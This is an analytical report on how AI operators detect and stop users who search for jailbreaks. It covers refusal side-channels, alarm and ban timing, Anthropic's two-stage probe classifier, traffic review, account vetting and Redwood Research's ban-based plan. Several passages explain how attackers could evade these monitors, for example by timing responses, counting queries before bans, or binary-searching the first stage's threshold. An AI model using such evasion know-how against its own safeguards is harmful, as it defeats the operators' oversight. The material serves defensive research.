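Using the same wording for every refusal is not enough to hide which component refused a request. An input classifier can block a request before the model writes anything, while the model's refusal takes time to write, so a user can tell them apart by response time. A user can also tell them apart by repeating the request, since usually only the model's answer varies. To make all refusals look alike, the operator would have to send a fixed message after a similar delay and store the outcome so that a repeated request gets the same response.

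Honest users would then lose the most helpful kind of refusal, in which the model explains the problem and offers help with part of the request. Developers would also lose information about why a customer's question was refused. They can report an error if a classifier wrongly blocked the question, or add context if the model misunderstood it.

One compromise is to give each refusal a reference number. The operator stores the component, category and score under that number, and its support staff can look them up if someone appeals. An attacker would have to appeal each refusal to learn these details.

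### When the alarm gives itself away

Like the classifier it protects, a monitor that watches for attacks reveals its verdict whenever it visibly reacts. If an operator bans an account immediately, the attacker can count the queries sent before the ban and open another account. After several bans, the attacker has a rough idea of how much probing triggers one. Slowing the account or filtering it more strictly reveals the same thing if the attacker sends the same prompts from a new account and compares the results.

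A random delay before the ban, as in Chen and colleagues' detector, makes it harder for an attacker to tell what caused it. An operator could also ban all suspicious accounts once a week, so that the attacker can't tell which query or even which day's work led to the ban. An attacker with many accounts could still compare the banned accounts with the rest, but would have to wait a week for each comparison.

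The delay applies only to the monitor's alarm about the account, so the system can still immediately block any prompt that reaches the threshold. The danger is that later prompts may get past the classifier before the operator acts.

In the previous section's example, the alarm on a service with 10 million accounts flagged 90 attackers and 10,000 honest users each month. The table compares three responses under these assumptions: a review takes one day and clears 99% of the honest users, each attacker sends 50 more queries during that day, and each query has a 1% chance of success, which a stricter filter reduces to 0.2%.

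| Response to an alarm | Attackers who succeed before suspension | Honest accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend at once | 0 | 10,000 |
| Review first, change nothing meanwhile | 36 | 100 |
| Review first, with a stricter filter meanwhile | 9 | 100 |

The right choice depends on what the attackers would obtain. Thirty-six successes may matter less than 9,900 needless suspensions if the attackers want insulting jokes, but even nine could be unacceptable if they want help with a biological weapon. The stricter filter is a reasonable compromise, although it blocks more of the 10,000 honest users' requests during the review and may alert attackers to the alarm.

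A system could also give false answers after an alarm, like the random ones in Quiring and colleagues' tests on decision trees. A mistaken alarm does little harm with a watermark detector, but a chatbot with the same policy could tell a pharmacist wrongly flagged as an attacker the wrong dose, so a plain refusal is safer. Tondi and colleagues suggest that a detector could instead switch to a more complex way of making decisions, which would still be meant to give correct answers.

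### Secrecy, explanations and outside testing

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an attacker can use in the next query, such as the exact score, which component acted and when the alarm went off. Attackers can still find boundaries from verdicts alone, but without these details they need more queries, which gives a warning system the time it needs.

An honest user whose work a classifier blocks once or twice a month needs only one or two explanations, while an attacker may need hundreds. An operator could therefore limit how many refusals it explains to each account. Naming one of four policy categories reveals at most 2 bits, so three explanations a month reveal at most 6 bits, slightly less than a single score with two decimals can reveal. An attacker with many accounts would get more, but so would an attacker who sees a label on every refusal, as developers do now on Anthropic's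 interface.

Appeals also help the operator measure its false alarms by identifying innocent people whose queries score near the threshold, the group it most needs for this purpose. If users don't know that a flag has slowed or restricted their accounts, they won't appeal, and the operator may mistake the lack of complaints for accuracy.

Operators can publish how a monitor works without publishing its settings. Blacklight, for example, has a public design but uses a secret number. An operator monitoring near-threshold scores could likewise publish the method but keep the score band and alarm level secret. Public designs allow outsiders to find weaknesses, as Feng and colleagues did with the early similarity detectors. The operator could also publish its false positive rate per account and the share of appeals that succeed, since an attacker couldn't use either figure to learn whether a particular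 prompt came close to being blocked.

Independent researchers need more detail than the public does. To check whether near-threshold scores give useful warnings, they need the scores, the threshold and the times of the alarms. The work on stealing model layers offers a precedent. OpenAI let the researchers attack its models and confirmed their results. At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the sizes of its newer models, and they published only after the affected companies had changed their interfaces. An operator could give researchers scores on similar terms, preferably on a separate copy of the system so that their tests don't set off alarms meant for real attackers.

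## How do AI companies use these signals today?

AI companies publish more about how they judge single exchanges than about how they watch accounts over time. Anthropic has described in detail a system that runs a second check, instead of refusing, when a score is moderately suspicious. The company also says it reviews traffic afterwards, vets some customers and disrupts abusive operations, but it gives few numbers on these efforts. No company appears to have said whether it uses near-threshold scores to detect users who are searching for a jailbreak.

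### A second check instead of a refusal

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has two stages. A linear probe, the cheap classifier described in the first section, scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a fairly low threshold, a stronger classifier based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then combines their raw values:

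z = 0.55 × (z from the probe) + 0.45 × (z from the stronger classifier)

Suppose the system refuses at a combined score of 0.80, and the probe gives two exchanges a *z* of 1, which is a score of 0.73. The stronger classifier gives the toxicology student's exchange a *z* of −4. The combined *z* is −1.25, a score of 0.22, so the student gets an answer. The stronger classifier gives the other exchange, an attacker's, a *z* of 3. The combined *z* is 1.90, a score of 0.87, so the system refuses.

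Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe sent on would produce about 110 times as many refusals.

This arrangement also uses much less compute. In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage. It read every exchange and passed on about 10%. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the earlier version averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that used by the first stage. A probe uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

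| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The jailbreak rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successes, so the differences are uncertain. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, testers would have had a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If it were as easy to break as the earlier two-stage system, the chance would have been 48%. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme found jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system that worked across all the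 questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate is not typical of Anthropic's newest models either. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in up to one in 20 sessions, whereas a rate of 0.05% per query would produce a refusal in only about one in 200 ten-query sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

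A company can also respond to a suspicious score by changing the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company can automatically add instructions that steer the model's reply if a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malicious software. An attacker who gets a vague answer can't easily tell whether a classifier reacted.

### Why the first check costs so little

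A probe reuses the activations a language model already computes. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with running a separate classifier. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing cost, while the study's illustrative figure for a probe is 0.1%. The better probes detected dangerous prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Using a probe as the first of two stages reduced the cost of filtering more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy.

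The probe that worked best as a first stage using very little compute keeps a running average of token scores, in which the newest token counts for half, and uses the highest value this average reaches. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.90 and the rest score 0.02, the ordinary average is only 0.03, but the running average passes 0.80 at the fourth of the ten tokens.

On a fixed collection of prompts, two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker can bypass the stronger second stage by getting the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence. They had not tested their probes against people trying to do this. In a test of the later system, people did attack both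 stages together.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics instead of jailbreaks. For biology, this stage is a fast classifier that determines whether a text is related to biology. Almost all of a biology student's questions would score high, so these scores would do little to separate students from attackers. A defender trying to detect an attacker's search would need the scores from the second stage.

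### One exchange at a time

Anthropic's two-stage system judges each exchange in the context of its conversation. The published design does not count how many of an account's exchanges reach the second stage, so by itself it does not detect an attacker who starts a new conversation after each failed attempt.

An operator could add such a count. Suppose the probe escalates 90% of attack exchanges and 5.5% of honest ones. Under the CUSUM rule, each escalation would then add 2.80 to the sum, and each exchange that isn't escalated would subtract 2.25. With the alarm level at 13.8, as before, five escalations in a row would raise an alarm, fast enough to stop many searches. But a virologist whose questions all go to the second stage would also raise an alarm after five questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate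 classifiers did. The combined score, which includes the stronger classifier's output, would probably be better evidence than a count of escalations.

In a system with two stages, an attacker's queries might gather near either stage's threshold. Suppose the probe escalates requests that score at least 0.30, and the stronger classifier would rate a particular request as forbidden with very high confidence, a *z* of 8. If the probe's score is 0.30, the combined score is 0.96 and the system refuses. If the probe's score is 0.29, the request never reaches the stronger classifier and the system allows it. An attacker who searches by repeatedly halving the range would therefore close in on a probe score of 0.30. A defender who watched only combined scores between 0.70 and 0.80 would see none of these queries, so the operator should store the probe's score for every exchange, including those it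 doesn't escalate.

### Reviewing traffic afterwards

A classifier that reviews traffic after the response is sent can be larger and slower, because no user is waiting for its result. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company uses such classifiers to identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks, and potentially to measure how often people discover new ones. The report covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports still lists this review among the company's protections.

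A late alarm can be useful if an attacker needs many answers. Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make such a weapon. In a public test of earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, which took each of them an estimated 33 hours or more. People who had completed seven questions needed at least three more hours of active effort for the last. An alarm soon after the first success could have prevented most of the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a little help.

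A late alarm can also help the company block the next attacker. Anthropic can generate variations on a newly discovered jailbreak and train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes. Testing takes another hour or two, and deployment sometimes takes days. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5% per question.

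Reviewers can use scores as an early warning only if the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An operator that kept those chats could score them later, but the scores could not have triggered an alarm at the time.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that investigators find patterns of abuse. Because they are a selection of the operations that Anthropic found, they can't be used to estimate what share of operations it missed.

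### Checking who the customer is

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which answers more questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply through verification programmes. When deciding who could have an earlier exemption from its classifiers, Anthropic checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information.

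Vetting could make an alarm on the general service more accurate, because some of the honest professionals most likely to score near the threshold would move to vetted accounts. It would help less with students and hobbyists, who may have no organisation to apply through. Attackers might also want to steal vetted accounts, so Anthropic monitors trusted customers' use and looks for leaked login keys.

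Ordinary accounts are harder to tie to a person, as in the operation mentioned earlier that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but these three were copying a competitor's abilities against its terms of service.

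Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think existing batch-level defences against such copying probably detect it only after the fact. They base this on public reports, including Anthropic's, because they did not have access to the companies' monitoring. As far as they know, companies' only real-time defences work on one response at a time. A real-time defence that looks at many queries together is difficult to build because the copiers use many accounts in different places. Brown and colleagues have attempted one with an experimental monitor that groups related requests from different accounts.

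Judging single responses is especially unlikely to stop copying. A common protection is to show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand such summaries into full reasoning, then trained a small model on the result. After further training by trial and error on mathematics problems, the small model did about as well as one trained on the original reasoning. Removing more information would also hurt honest customers, since a researcher and a copier may both ask for the same proof.

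Near-threshold scores would probably not help much here, because a request for a mathematical proof scores low whoever sends it. The exception is copying in a field that the classifiers already cover. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly stopped a competitor that wanted to copy the model's skills in that field. A jailbreak search leaves more evidence than ordinary copying, so the judgement about hindsight may not fully apply to it, but detecting one poses the same problem of linking accounts.

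### Can bans make up for weak classifiers?

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, argues that a company can prevent the worst misuse even if each of its classifiers often fails. Someone who wants an AI's help with a biological weapon probably needs answers to hundreds of questions, and the company has to catch only one of them to ban the person and notify the police.

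In Redwood Research's example, experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and each of an attacker's queries has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker sends 100 queries, the chance of catching them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

This calculation depends on the number of queries and assumes that errors are independent. In the last column of the table, the average detection rate is still 5% per query, but half the attackers have a disguise that the monitors never detect.

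| Queries the attacker needs | Caught, if every attacker's queries have a 5% chance | Caught, if half the attackers' queries have a 10% chance and the others' have none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

Redwood Research recognises that its plan fails if an attacker can reliably fool both the model and its monitors. It proposes several different monitors, some of which see only part of the text, so that one disguise is unlikely to fool them all. It also expects attackers to be banned before they find a disguise that fools every monitor. The plan therefore needs some early warning that an attacker is trying to find one, and the proposed monitors check for attempted jailbreaks as well as dangerous questions.

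The plan also requires that the general model know little biology and that a separate, more expensive service answer biology questions. Customers of that service would have to show identification such as a passport, so that a banned person couldn't simply open another account. Before relying on the system, the company would hire biologists and AI experts to attack it, and would require a very high chance of catching them within about 50 varied queries.

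This plan uses moderate scores. The company might only be able to afford human review of the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, but it could refuse the top 2% or send them to a weaker model. Redwood Research points out that these refusals would give attackers feedback for refining their prompts, so the company would also have to look for people doing that.

An attacker may finish before an expert reads the first suspicious query. Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts that have many queries waiting for review. A rate limit, which caps the number of queries an account can send in a given period, could also give reviewers more time, but it would slow down honest biologists too. If an attacker needs 100 answers and can ask 20 questions a day, reviewers have up to five days to catch the attack.

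A detection rate of 99.4% may also be too low if there are many attackers. With 200 of them, about one would get through on average. Redwood Research suggests that if more than three police investigations were open at once, the company should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Redwood Research thinks detection can be less reliable per query for cybercrime, because the danger comes from doing a large amount of ordinary criminal work more cheaply. Keeping damage below $100 million might require preventing 100,000 successful queries, so missing a few hundred would matter much less. But a company can't easily require a passport check for all programming help. Without one, banned customers can return, and the company may only be able to estimate the total damage and tighten its rules if it gets too high.

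Current practice meets these conditions only in part. Anthropic assumes an attacker needs dozens of queries, which gives fewer chances of detection than hundreds would. If an attacker needs 36 answers and each query has a 5% chance of being detected, 84% of attackers would be caught. Catching 99.4% would require a chance of about 13% per query. The fraudulent accounts used for copying suggest that bans alone would not keep out a well-funded attacker. The AI Security Institute's automated search did not measure how well bans work, because its test accounts were exempt from them.

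### Holding a model back

Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 before its classifiers were precise because it initially blocked almost all biology questions. It said in August that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

By November, Anthropic had accepted such a delay for newer models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

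The same essay announces a separate delay, which some coverage combined with the first. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

The passage about the release pause doesn't specify what standard the classifiers failed to meet, or whether better account monitoring could have made up for the weakness. The pause suggests that Anthropic did not consider its reviews and bans enough to replace strong classifiers, at least for its most capable models.

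### The numbers that are missing

No company appears to publish how its scores are distributed near the threshold, how many queries an attacker typically makes before its monitoring reacts, or what share of the accounts it bans belongs to innocent people. Counting successful appeals would give only a minimum for the last figure, because some innocent people don't appeal.

The published figures measure how often the system interrupts users (it refuses 0.05% of queries) and how hard it is to break (one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts). They don't measure whether the system could have recognised the person who found that jailbreak during the estimated 30 hours of work it took.

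Anthropic may have data that could show whether scores below the blocking threshold give early warning of attacks. It pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 to find jailbreaks that work across many questions, and its 2025 safeguards report says it will run its monitoring classifiers on these testers to see how well the classifiers identify people who get past its defences. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had also built an automated attacker and compared it with paid testers on the same eight questions, using three generations of its biology classifiers. The company knows which accounts were attacking and can check when each first succeeded, so it could calculate how many would have triggered an alarm before then. It could also apply the same alarm to ordinary customers to count false alarms.
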